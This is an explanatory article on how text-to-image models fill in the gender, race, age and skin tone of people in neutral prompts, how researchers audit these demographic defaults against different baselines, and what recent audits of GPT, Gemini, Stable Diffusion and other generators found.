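# Stereotypes and the default human in AI-generated images

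## How an image is made from a prompt, and what it means to amplify a stereotype

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion brought the technology to a wide public in 2022, and people now use it to illustrate news stories, children's books, advertisements and slides. Many of the pictures show people, but the prompts rarely describe those people in full. Someone who types "a photo of a nurse" hasn't specified a gender, skin colour or age, but the nurse in the picture will appear to have all three.

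Researchers call this kind of prompt neutral, and they call the kind of person a model draws most often in response its demographic default. Many studies compare these defaults with labour statistics, with the images the models learned from, or with an even split between groups. Their findings often seem to contradict each other, but much of the confusion clears up when you know how a model produces a picture and what each study compares the defaults with.

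### From noise to picture

Developers train an image model on a very large collection of images, each paired with text, usually a caption or label from the web page where the image appeared. LAION-5B, an open collection, has more than five billion such pairs. Companies tend to describe their collections only in general terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for example, lists public internet material, data from partner firms, and material from users and human trainers. The model learns from these pairs which visual patterns tend to go with which words. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, the model learns to associate the word with women, as well as with uniforms and hospital corridors.

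Most models since 2022 work by diffusion. During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to a clean image, and a neural network estimates the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the caption. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, write the mixture as zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε, where z₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and the weights αₜ and σₜ set how much of each is present at step t. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, estimates the noise given the prompt, removes some of it, and repeats. The original method needed about a thousand of these steps; later methods need about twenty.

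*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes two other parts of the system, one before the loop that removes noise and one after it. First, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that steer the noise removal. If the encoder already places "doctor" closer to men than to women, the steering is skewed toward men from the start. The loop usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

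Every run begins with fresh noise, so the same prompt gives a different person each time. Within a run, different details seem to settle at different steps. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28 and answer questions about the unfinished picture, including some about things the prompt had left open. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while answers about clothing, hair and colour improved a good deal. That fits a process that places a figure in the frame before giving it a hairstyle, though a detail the language model could not read at step 6 may already have been there in some form.

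Some newer systems work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, which means that it produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, much as a chatbot produces words. A sketch in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a diffusion stage after the piecewise one. OpenAI declined to say which approach the successor, Images 2.0, uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Images 2.0 also has a "thinking mode" that can turn "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). All these systems still have to fill in what the prompt omits, but a model with a thinking mode may do so in text, before it makes any picture.

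### Why a neutral prompt forces a choice

A text description can omit details that a picture usually has to show, as Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran argued early on in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022). The phrase "a boss addressing workers" doesn't specify the boss's gender, but a realistic picture of the scene has to show a particular person. When the prompt leaves out such a detail, they argued, a model will probably fall back on correlations in its training data and depict the boss as a man.

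They saw two solutions. The system can keep the image as vague as the prompt, by drawing a stick figure or a person seen from behind, or it can return several pictures, so that a request for "a boss" brings back a range of people. They thought the second was more workable in practice. Because one picture of one person cannot be diverse, any judgement about diversity has to be about many pictures.

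Models seldom leave a person's gender, skin colour or age ambiguous. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, generated 408 images with each of three systems, from prompts such as "portrait of a friendly person", and labelled them by hand. At least one of the three annotators found no cue to gender in 0 to 6% of the images, depending on the system. For skin colour the range was 1 to 6%, and for age 4 to 11%. These images showed people facing away, faces hidden behind objects and, occasionally, purple skin. The word "portrait" strongly implies a visible face, so looser prompts would leave more room for ambiguity.

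*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this filling-in "attribute hallucination", with examples such as "a doctor" who is consistently a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. The label is a little unfair, because a realistic picture of a doctor has to show some gender and some skin tone. Developers can still avoid showing the same ones every time.

Recent models still have strong defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) finds them in two commercial generators, even for prompts as simple as "someone". For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 scenes that each touch on a recorded stereotype without naming the trait. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of the images and its opposite in 5%; the rest showed neither clearly. Dai and colleagues had kept only the scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, where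 Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so these rates don't describe everyday use. But GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Stable Diffusion 3, which played no part in the selection, also leaned towards the stereotype, all averaging above 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is most stereotyped.

### Plausible pictures, a false set

Suppose 60% of the people in a profession are men, and a user asks for a hundred pictures of its members. A system that draws men and women in proportion returns about sixty men and forty women, while one that always draws the most likely case returns a hundred men. Someone would have to look at many of those hundred pictures to see that they misrepresent the profession, because each one is plausible on its own.

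A developer who rewards accuracy one picture at a time gets a system that always draws the most likely case. Consider a profession that is 60% men, where each drawing is scored by whether its gender matches that of a real member picked at random. The system that always draws a man is right 60% of the time, while the proportional system is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. The first system scores higher even though its pictures, taken together, misrepresent the profession.

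Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, worked this out for a related task, reconstructing a sharp photograph from a blurred one. Suppose a collection is 80% dogs and 20% cats, and the photographs are so blurred that a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blur. By Bayes' rule, even the most catlike blur has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, chance of coming from a dog. A system that maximises accuracy therefore draws a dog every time. When they ran an existing reconstruction program, PULSE, on such a mix, it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. Their alternative picks at random among the possible originals, each in proportion to its probability. It turned roughly as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, so the overall shares were preserved.

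Image generators pick at random, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o suggest that in 2025 they often produced the same gender almost every time for a given prompt. The company ran each prompt twenty times, using prompts for a single person such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". Only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender, so for more than half of them GPT-4o gave the same gender all twenty times. For the older DALL·E 3, 35% produced more than one gender. If a prompt had a 60:40 chance of producing a man or a woman, twenty images of the same gender would turn up in about one run in 27,000. For such a run to be as likely as not, one gender must have a probability of about 97%. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 contains no comparable figures.

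The training data may not be the only cause of this. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained models fixed and changed only the settings that control how noise becomes an image. One of these was the guidance scale. Raising it makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Changing the settings could strengthen or weaken a skew.

### Three baselines

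Stereotype amplification means that an imbalance in a model's output is in the same direction as in a baseline figure, but larger. Roos and colleagues warn that studies that use the word "amplification" do not all use the same baseline. Three baselines are in common use.

One baseline for measuring amplification is the real population or workforce. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked whether Stable Diffusion reduces, reflects or exaggerates the demographic imbalances in American occupations. Women were a slight majority of flight attendants in the official statistics and 100% of those in the images. Another baseline is the training data. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training images and about 10% of those in the output. The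 last baseline is an equal split, which requires no statistics but does require deciding which groups to count.

An invented job shows how much hangs on the choice. Say that a model draws canal inspectors, and 70% of them look like men.

| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Men in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce of country A | 60% | 70% | Amplified |
| Workforce of country B | 70% | 70% | Faithful |
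| Training images | 80% | 70% | Reduced |
| Equal split | 50% | 70% | 20 points too many men |

The pictures are the same in every row. A newspaper in country A could fairly report that the model exaggerates the male dominance of canal inspection, and the developer could fairly reply that the model tones down the imbalance found on the web. Comparing the pictures with an equal split only measures how far the output is from even, because an equal split has no imbalance to amplify.

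The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the images with workforce statistics helps show whether they would mislead people about the world, although a model used worldwide has no single workforce to match. Comparing them with the training data helps identify the cause of a skew. Roos and colleagues point out that Bianchi and colleagues' comparison with American statistics cannot identify the cause, because a model that copies a skewed web exactly and one that exaggerates a milder skew may produce identical pictures. The first model would need better data, while the second would need changes to training or sampling.

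An equal split is openly a goal. Its supporters can object that matching the workforce turns today's inequalities into a target, while opponents can say that an equal split misrepresents jobs that really are lopsided. OpenAI says that its figures do not imply any single "correct" balance. Smith and colleagues found that even studies that do commit to a target mostly report the distance from it without saying how much would be acceptable. All of these comparisons also require a human rater or an image classifier to label who in the pictures looks like a man.

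### Repetition and harm

"Repetition" has three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that one type recurs across a model's outputs, as with the hundred female flight attendants, which can be established by counting pictures. It can mean that viewers see the type again and again. Bianchi and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research linking repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility, but testing whether generated images have the same effect requires experiments on people. It can also mean that generated images enter the training data of later models, which is possible wherever developers collect pictures from the open web. A badly skewed model that hardly anyone uses repeats a type only in the first sense, though a picture can end up in a training set even if nobody ever looks at it.

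The harm most often at issue is representational, which means that depictions demean a group, reduce it to a type or leave it out. Allocative harm is the unequal distribution of things such as jobs, loans and housing. Pictures of male engineers don't in themselves deny any woman a job, and whether they make employers more likely to do so is an empirical question.

Representational harm can also be invisible in any single image. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a portrait of a Black woman and the words "an angry person". Neither is offensive alone, but a system that returns the portrait in response to those words may reproduce an old stereotype.

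## How researchers measure who appears in generated images

Patterns like these only show up across many pictures, so researchers look for them with audits. An auditor sends a model the same prompts many times, records who appears in the pictures, and compares the totals with a baseline. Choices at each step can shift the result by ten points or more.

### From prompts to percentages

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* follows the usual sequence. The auditor ran four prompts of similar meaning, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on two commercial generators, producing 3,200 images. The auditor left every setting except image size at its default, as most users would. Software then found the largest face in each image, turned it upright, and estimated its gender, race, age and skin tone.

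The software found a face in all 3,200 pictures, which the paper attributes to the word "photorealistic". Leaving out pictures with no usable face can distort the count. For instance, if a model usually draws male surgeons in masks and female surgeons without them, the software will miss more of the men.

Researchers next need a baseline to compare the images with. Workforce statistics are easy to look up for many jobs, but training data are harder to use. Roos and colleagues studied pictures of lawyers but gave no figure for the gender balance of lawyers in LAION-5B, because captions on the web differ from the prompts people type. A photograph captioned "Jane Smith joins our Chicago office" may well show a lawyer, but a search for "lawyer" would miss it.

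Any percentage from an audit is an estimate because each image starts from random noise. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of images. If a model draws women half the time, the margin is about ±31 points with 10 images and ±10 points with 100, so an auditor could easily count 41 or 59 women in 100 images. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, so reaching ±5 points takes 400.

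Sample sizes vary widely. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, list nine earlier audits, which range from 6 images for each of 1,016 prompts to 10,000 images for each of 40. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, made ten images per prompt, in what they call a pilot. Seven of the ten chief executives drawn by DALL·E 3 were women, but a model equally likely to draw a man or a woman would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Google's Imagen 4.0 drew no women among ten software engineers, which is good evidence of a male skew but poor evidence of its size. A model with an even split would produce that result about once in a thousand runs, while one that draws women a quarter of the time would produce it in about one run in 18.

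The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but often they aren't. A seed is a number that fixes the starting noise. The same seed with the same prompt and settings normally gives the same picture, and with a slightly different prompt it often gives a similar one. An auditor who reuses ten seeds in prompts for ten jobs has a hundred pictures but only ten starting points. Reusing seeds helps when comparing prompts, but the total sample is then less informative than a hundred independent pictures would be.

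Prompts cause a bigger problem. Suppose an auditor makes 100 images for each of 50 prompts and pools all 5,000. The formula gives a margin of ±1.4 points. But if the correlation between images from the same prompt is 0.2, the auditor must divide 5,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. That leaves the equivalent of 240 independent images and a margin of ±6.3 points. The true correlation may well be higher, given how often GPT-4o drew the same gender twenty times in a row. Results also depend on a prompt's wording. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 28% for "someone". More images improve the estimate for one prompt, but a claim about a model in general needs more prompts.

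### Classifiers, chatbots and human raters

A person or a program then labels each picture. The cheapest option is a face classifier such as DeepFace, an open-source library, or FairFace, whose developers trained it on photographs balanced across racial groups. These programs can label thousands of faces quickly and consistently, but not always correctly.

The best-known evidence on face classifiers' errors is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. As *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* recounts, commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Some of the companies later narrowed the gap. Those figures come from older products and photographs of real people, so they don't measure DeepFace's error rate on generated faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* uses DeepFace to label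 gender and race and treats the labels as proxies, but it doesn't report how often human raters agreed with them.

Classifier errors can greatly distort results. If 20% of the people in a model's images are women, and a classifier recognises 70% of the women and mistakes 1% of the men for women, the measured share of women is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 14.8%, about a quarter too low. Generating more images would not help, because the classifier would make the same mistakes on those. An auditor who knows both error rates can calculate the true share: (0.148 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 0.20. Small errors matter most for rare groups. If a classifier labels 3% of white faces as Hispanic, a model that draws only white people will appear to draw 3% Hispanic people.

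Auditors can also label images with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and an auditor checks whether a picture's embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man". But CLIP is itself biased. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises experiments in which CLIP linked photographs of white people more strongly with patriotism than it did photographs of Asian, Black or Latino people. Many generators also use a version of CLIP to process the prompt, so the labeller and the generator may have the same biases.

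Auditors increasingly use a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts images, to classify the people in generated images. Mucher and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put each face into one of five racial categories. They compared its labels for 300 images with those of two team members using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between each person and Gemini, so Gemini agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was much worse, at 0.46 on a related measure. Gemini tended to label people as Hispanic when the human raters saw them as white, and the human raters also disagreed with each other.

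Human raters are slow and need rules for difficult cases. In the audit by Raza and colleagues, at least two of four annotators labelled each image and resolved disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. The researchers excluded everyone who didn't look Asian, Black or White before calculating the racial percentages. One result was 17% Asian and 83% White, which must come from only six people, one Asian and five White.

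### Measuring skin tone

Classifying people by skin tone avoids some of the difficulty with racial categories, because software can measure colour directly. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types and makes finer distinctions among light tones than among dark ones. The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten steps and covers dark skin better, but researchers have criticised it too, partly because its colours don't reproduce consistently in print. Mucher and colleagues found it hard to tell neighbouring Monk steps apart by sampling colours, so they used continuous measurements instead, mainly L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white.

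*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites experiments that found lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. The audit's software therefore treated the brightest part of the background as white and corrected the colours to match. Without such a correction, the warm light common in generated images makes skin measure darker, and an audit can underestimate how light-skinned the people in a model's images are. The software also masked out eyes, eyebrows, lips and nostrils, and averaged the most common skin colours, which reduced the effect of glare and shadow.

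Mucher and colleagues dealt with lighting mainly through the prompt. They always asked for a front-facing portrait in the style of an ID photo, with a neutral expression and a clean background. These pictures are easier to measure but less like the ones most people ask for, and shadows can still affect them.

The effect of makeup on measured skin tone is harder to remove. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, women's skin measured darker than men's, but many of the women wore blush and warm-toned contouring where the software sampled their skin, so makeup may explain some of the gap. Skin tone is also not a substitute for perceived race. The people Google's generator drew for "a person" averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, near the middle, yet DeepFace classified 96% of the people the generator drew across all prompts as white.

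### Comparing pictures with pictures

Some methods avoid labelling individuals. For *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) first generated a set of reference pictures. They combined 17 descriptions of ethnicity with four of gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person") into 68 prompts, and ran them on DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The vision-language model BLIP turned each of the 2,040 pictures into an embedding that mainly represented the person's appearance. An algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar pictures.

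The researchers then generated pictures of 146 jobs and matched each picture to the cluster it fitted best. The clusters have no assigned identity, but the prompts behind them show roughly what they contain. One cluster, made up mostly of pictures from prompts for white men or for a "person" of unspecified gender, accounted for 40% of the job pictures. Four of the largest clusters in which "woman" was a leading term together accounted for about 26%.

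The systems differed a great deal. When jobs are ranked by their share of women, women make up 47% of American workers in the middle fifth. For those jobs, clusters associated with "woman" held 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from version 2 and 6% from DALL·E 2. In the fifth of jobs with the most Black workers, 22% of workers are Black, and clusters associated with "Black" held 17%, 16% and 5% of the three systems' pictures, respectively.

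These figures are better for comparing systems with each other than for measuring the gap with the workforce, because a cluster associated with "woman" can contain other people and women can land in other clusters. A check of the words two programs used to describe the pictures gave similar results for gender. A captioning program used a gendered term for 98% of the job pictures and a question-answering program for 46%, and in both cases about 30% of those terms referred to women. Luccioni and colleagues also blended faces into composites, which are blurrier when the faces vary more. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) adapts the clustering method to group pictures by other attributes.

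*T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures associations by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. To test whether a model links careers with men, the researchers generated pictures of "a person" focusing on a career, then male and female versions of the same scene. They used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were, and scored each gender-neutral picture by subtracting its average similarity to the female pictures from its average similarity to the male ones. They did the same for family scenes, then divided the difference between the two average scores by the spread of the scores to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

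The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. A positive effect means that the first concept was closer to "pleasant" or "male" than the second was.

| Concepts compared | Attributes | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| European American, African American | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
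| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| Straight, gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Judaism, Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| Careers, family | Male, female | 0.64 | below 0.001 |

The skin tone result runs against the usual stereotype, since dark skin was closer to "pleasant". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites the study for the opposite finding. The result may also be due to chance, because running eight tests makes a false positive more likely. The standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and only the results for flowers, sexuality and careers meet it.

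A small check with students raises doubts about CLIP as a measure. Three students looked at 20 neutral pictures for each concept. They judged 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the arts pictures to be closer to "male", a wider gap than for careers (75%) and family (40%). Yet CLIP scores showed no significant difference between science and arts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may add biases of its own. But the method works even when a picture shows no clear face or no person at all.

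*SCALEX* (2025) describes how to look for defaults inside the model by checking whether its internal representation of "a doctor" is closer to "male" or "female". This requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies rarely give outsiders.

### Finding biases nobody listed

An audit that checks only gender and race will miss other patterns, such as a model always giving programmers glasses. In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) therefore asked GPT-3, a language model, to suggest which biases might matter for each prompt and to write altered prompts for each bias, such as a male and a female version. They generated 48 images from each original and altered prompt, then used a vision-language model to answer questions about what the images showed.

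They then measured how much the answers for the original prompt overlapped with those for each altered one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pictures of "a programmer" score 0.6 against the male version and 0.2 against the female one, both scores are 0.2 away from their average of 0.4. The most lopsided result possible, 1 and 0, would put both scores 0.5 away from their average, so the bias score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Equal overlaps give a bias score of zero, which can mean either that the original pictures are diverse or that they resemble neither version.

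*OpenBias* (2024) describes a similar system. A language model suggests possible biases from a set of captions, the generator makes the pictures, and a question-answering model checks how far they depart from an even split. Its follow-up, *GradBias* (2024), traces how each word in a prompt affects a bias and finds that even neutral words can shift it considerably.

These systems can find only the biases that the language model suggests. *MineTheGap* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for a hedgehog in a rattan basket. OpenBias's language model suggested the type of animal and the basket's material, but the prompt already specified both, so nothing was left to test. In *AutoDebias* (2025), OpenBias identified biases with 31% accuracy, compared with 92% for the paper's own method. The comparison favoured AutoDebias, though, because annotators had picked test images that clearly showed a bias,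 whereas OpenBias looks for skews across a whole set of images.

Another approach is to search the images for biases without a list drawn up in advance. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) describes software that does this by sorting images of each occupation in ten different ways. The direction of bias it found matched human judgement 72% of the time. DALL·E 3 did comparatively well on familiar biases, but the software found others that the model's safeguards seemed to miss.

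Broad measures of bias can also miss how models depict people. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024, with three pictures of each of 100 random objects. Among other things, they counted items that the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as a tree behind an apple. General-purpose models improved over time by this standard, but a model can stop adding unrequested items and still draw only male surgeons.

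### Surnames, places and jobs

In November 2026, Mucher and colleagues proposed a method that borrows from American discrimination law. Courts accept that treating people differently by neighbourhood or surname can reveal racial discrimination even when nobody mentions race. The prompts likewise use stand-ins for race, asking for "a person from" a named place, "a person with the last name" of a particular family, or "a person who works as" a given job. Census data give the racial make-up of each group. The team chose 50 places, 50 surnames and 50 jobs, and made 100 images for each prompt on three models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs.

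The researchers measured the distance between the pictures and the census by adding up the differences across racial categories and halving the total. Suppose a town is 60% White, 20% Black, 10% Asian and 10% Hispanic, and the pictures are 80% White, 5% Black, 10% Asian and 5% Hispanic. The differences add up to 40 points, so the distance is 0.20, meaning a fifth of the pictures would have to change category to match the town. With 100 images and four groups of equal size, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.07, even if the model's underlying proportions matched the census.

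The averages were far above that: 0.31 for Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen was the most extreme, with only 172 people classed as Black in an experiment that should have produced about 15,000 images. Its share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%, and it drew far too many white people for "a person from Baltimore". Names with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 on every model. But the models drew too few Black people for surnames such as Charles, which many Black Americans share with people of other races.

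Stable Diffusion ranks last by distance from the US census, partly because it drew many Asian people, as a model aimed at the world's population would. This measure misses that Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones. The people classed as Black in its images had an average lightness (L*) of 32, compared with 48 for Flux and 50 for Imagen.

The team also used face-recognition software to look for homogenization, measuring how closely faces resembled each other within and between groups. On all three models, people classed as Black looked more alike than people in other groups did. In Imagen's pictures, average similarity was 0.41 among the darkest faces and 0.18 among those of medium tone, although the darkest group had only 40 images. The software itself could account for some of this. Tests by the American standards agency NIST have found that face-recognition systems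 confuse people in some demographic groups far more often than in others, and software that is poor at telling dark faces apart will rate them as similar even when they aren't.

Mucher and colleagues picked places, names and jobs where each racial group is well represented. Their prompts therefore aren't a random sample of American life, which limits what the averages mean. They also used fast, cheap versions of the models. They say they mainly wanted to test the method, and they don't argue that matching the census is the right goal.

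### Labelling people by their looks

A deeper objection to most of these audits is that nobody can reliably tell a real person's gender or ethnicity from a photograph, and a generated person has neither. A program that sorts faces into "male" and "female" has to rely on cues such as long hair, makeup and jaw shape. An audit may therefore count a woman with short hair as a man, which repeats the sort of stereotype it was meant to measure. These audits also leave out non-binary people. The captioning program that Luccioni and colleagues used never produced the term "non-binary". "Hispanic" is similarly hard to identify from an image because it describes a person's origin rather than their appearance.

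The usual reply is that viewers respond to appearance. Someone who sees fifty pictures of engineers doesn't know how any of them would identify, but does form an impression of who engineers are. Luccioni and colleagues argue that generated people lack social attributes but have features that viewers read as social markers, so they grouped pictures by resemblance. To compare these clusters with the workforce, they still had to decide which ones corresponded to "woman" and "Black".

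The reply works if "perceived gender" means what viewers perceive. In that case, human raters who come from the intended audience and can answer "unclear" are a better choice than a classifier that must always pick a gender. The same pictures could then get different results in Brazil and Norway, and disagreement between raters would partly be a finding about the pictures.

### Old audits, new products

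Audits take months, and image models change faster. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as they stood on 28 January 2026. Dai and colleagues used the scenes they wrote to test GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. *BiasIG* (2026) covers eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and several derived from its successor, SDXL. All except version 1.5 produced images that were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. Raza and colleagues tested DALL·E 3, Imagen 4.0 and Grok-2 Image, along with two open models. None of these audits covers GPT Image 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or GPT Image 2.6, which followed on 4 November.

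Auditors may not know exactly what they tested, even if they know the model's name. Luccioni and colleagues could reach DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's servers, so they couldn't tell whether the company was altering their prompts or changing the model from one day to the next.

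## Who appears when the prompt says only "a person"

The simplest prompt in these audits, "a person", includes no job, place or activity that could explain a skew, so any look that most of the pictures share comes from the system itself. Researchers who try such prompts often conclude that a model's default person is a white man. That conclusion can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

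The claim that an image model's default person is a white man can mean that white men appear more often than any other group, which anyone can check by counting pictures. It can also mean that the model's average person is a white man, so that blending hundreds of its outputs gives a face that looks white and male. Or it can mean that white men are the norm and need no description, while women and people of other races are exceptions that have to be described.

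Suppose a model responds to "a person" with 60 images of pale young men and 40 of dark-skinned old women. Its default is a pale young man, while its average is a middle-aged person with light brown skin and no obvious gender, who looks like none of the people in the images. To find out whether the men are the norm, a researcher has to check whether the system handles the two groups differently, for example by labelling a picture of one of the men "a person" and a picture of one of the women "an old woman".

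### Two products, opposite genders

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* provides the fullest recent count, in an audit of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. For the people pictured, the table gives the share that software classed as women, the mean estimated age, and the mean skin tone on the Monk scale, where 10 is darkest.

| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini | Age, GPT | Age, Gemini | Skin tone, GPT | Skin tone, Gemini |
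|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 1% | 87% | 33.7 | 24.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| "a person" | 36% | 99% | 31.2 | 28.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| "an individual" | 8% | 90% | 32.9 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| "someone" | 73% | 100% | 29.0 | 28.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| All four | 29% | 94% | 31.7 | 26.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The two products had opposite gender defaults: 93.7% of Gemini's people looked like women, and 70.6% of GPT's looked like men. Gemini's default held for every wording, but GPT's varied widely. In GPT's pictures, "a human being" almost always produced a man, "a person" produced one about two times in three, and "someone" produced a woman 72.5% of the time. When all the pictures are pooled, 61.5% of the people look like women, which seems like a mild imbalance only because the two products' defaults partly cancel out.

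The software classed nearly everyone as white, 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. The two models differed more in the remaining 115 of the 3,200 people. The software classed 42 of Gemini's as Latino or Hispanic, 23 as Middle Eastern and none as Black or Asian. It classed 38 of GPT's as Black, six as Latino or Hispanic and six as Asian.

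GPT and Gemini shared a racial default but differed on gender. In early 2026, the default person was a white man in GPT's images for three of the four wordings, all except "someone", and in Gemini's images for none of them. The paper suggests that Google may have overcorrected an older male bias while OpenAI stayed closer to the raw web, but counting outputs can't show whether either company did so.

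Both products also drew young adults, with mean ages of 27 and 32, and the audit found few children or pensioners. All four prompts included the word "photorealistic", which may itself produce polished portraits, a style in which young adults are common.

The skin tone results are harder to interpret. On the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, about nine in ten of GPT's people fell into the two lightest types. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's people fell into the middle types, III and IV, and almost none into the two darkest. Gemini's people measured darker, but nearly all of them were women. Makeup may have darkened women's measured skin, so it could also explain some of the gap between the products.

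GPT's results complicate that explanation. The people it drew for "someone" were mostly women, yet their skin measured slightly lighter than that of the people it drew for "a human being", who were nearly all men. If makeup darkened women's skin by the same amount everywhere, the people drawn for "someone" should have measured darker. Part of the overall difference in skin tone between women and men may be because Gemini drew most of the women and its people measured darker.

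### Who gets called simply "a person"

The evidence that white people are a norm in the third sense comes from research on markedness rather than from these counts. Markedness began as an idea in linguistics. "Lioness" is marked because it adds an ending to "lion", which can stand for the whole species. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes how scholars later extended the idea to social groups. For instance, American writers often mention a person's race only when the person isn't white.

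If people caption photographs in the same way, this habit can shape a model's default. For example, a training set might have pictures of 700 white people and 300 Black people, with captions that mention race for 5% of the white people and half of the Black people. The captions that don't mention race would then describe 665 white people and 150 Black people. A model trained on this set would learn to link the plain word "person" with pictures that are 82% white, although the whole set is 70% white.

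*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, shows the same pattern. The study used 86,744 photographs from FairFace, sampling equal numbers from each of seven racial groups. CLIP compared every photograph with the caption "a photo of a person" and with seven captions that each named a race. The caption that named no race scored highest for 47.9% of white people, about 17% of Middle Eastern people, and 5% or less of each of the other five groups (Black, Latino or Hispanic, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian).

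They repeated the test with captions that named a gender or an age range. Against the gender captions, CLIP ranked the plain caption first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Against the age captions, it ranked the plain caption first for 58% of people in their thirties, 7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten. CLIP also began to favour the age captions at a younger age for women than for men. Among people in their fifties, it ranked the plain caption first for 47% of men and 25% of women.

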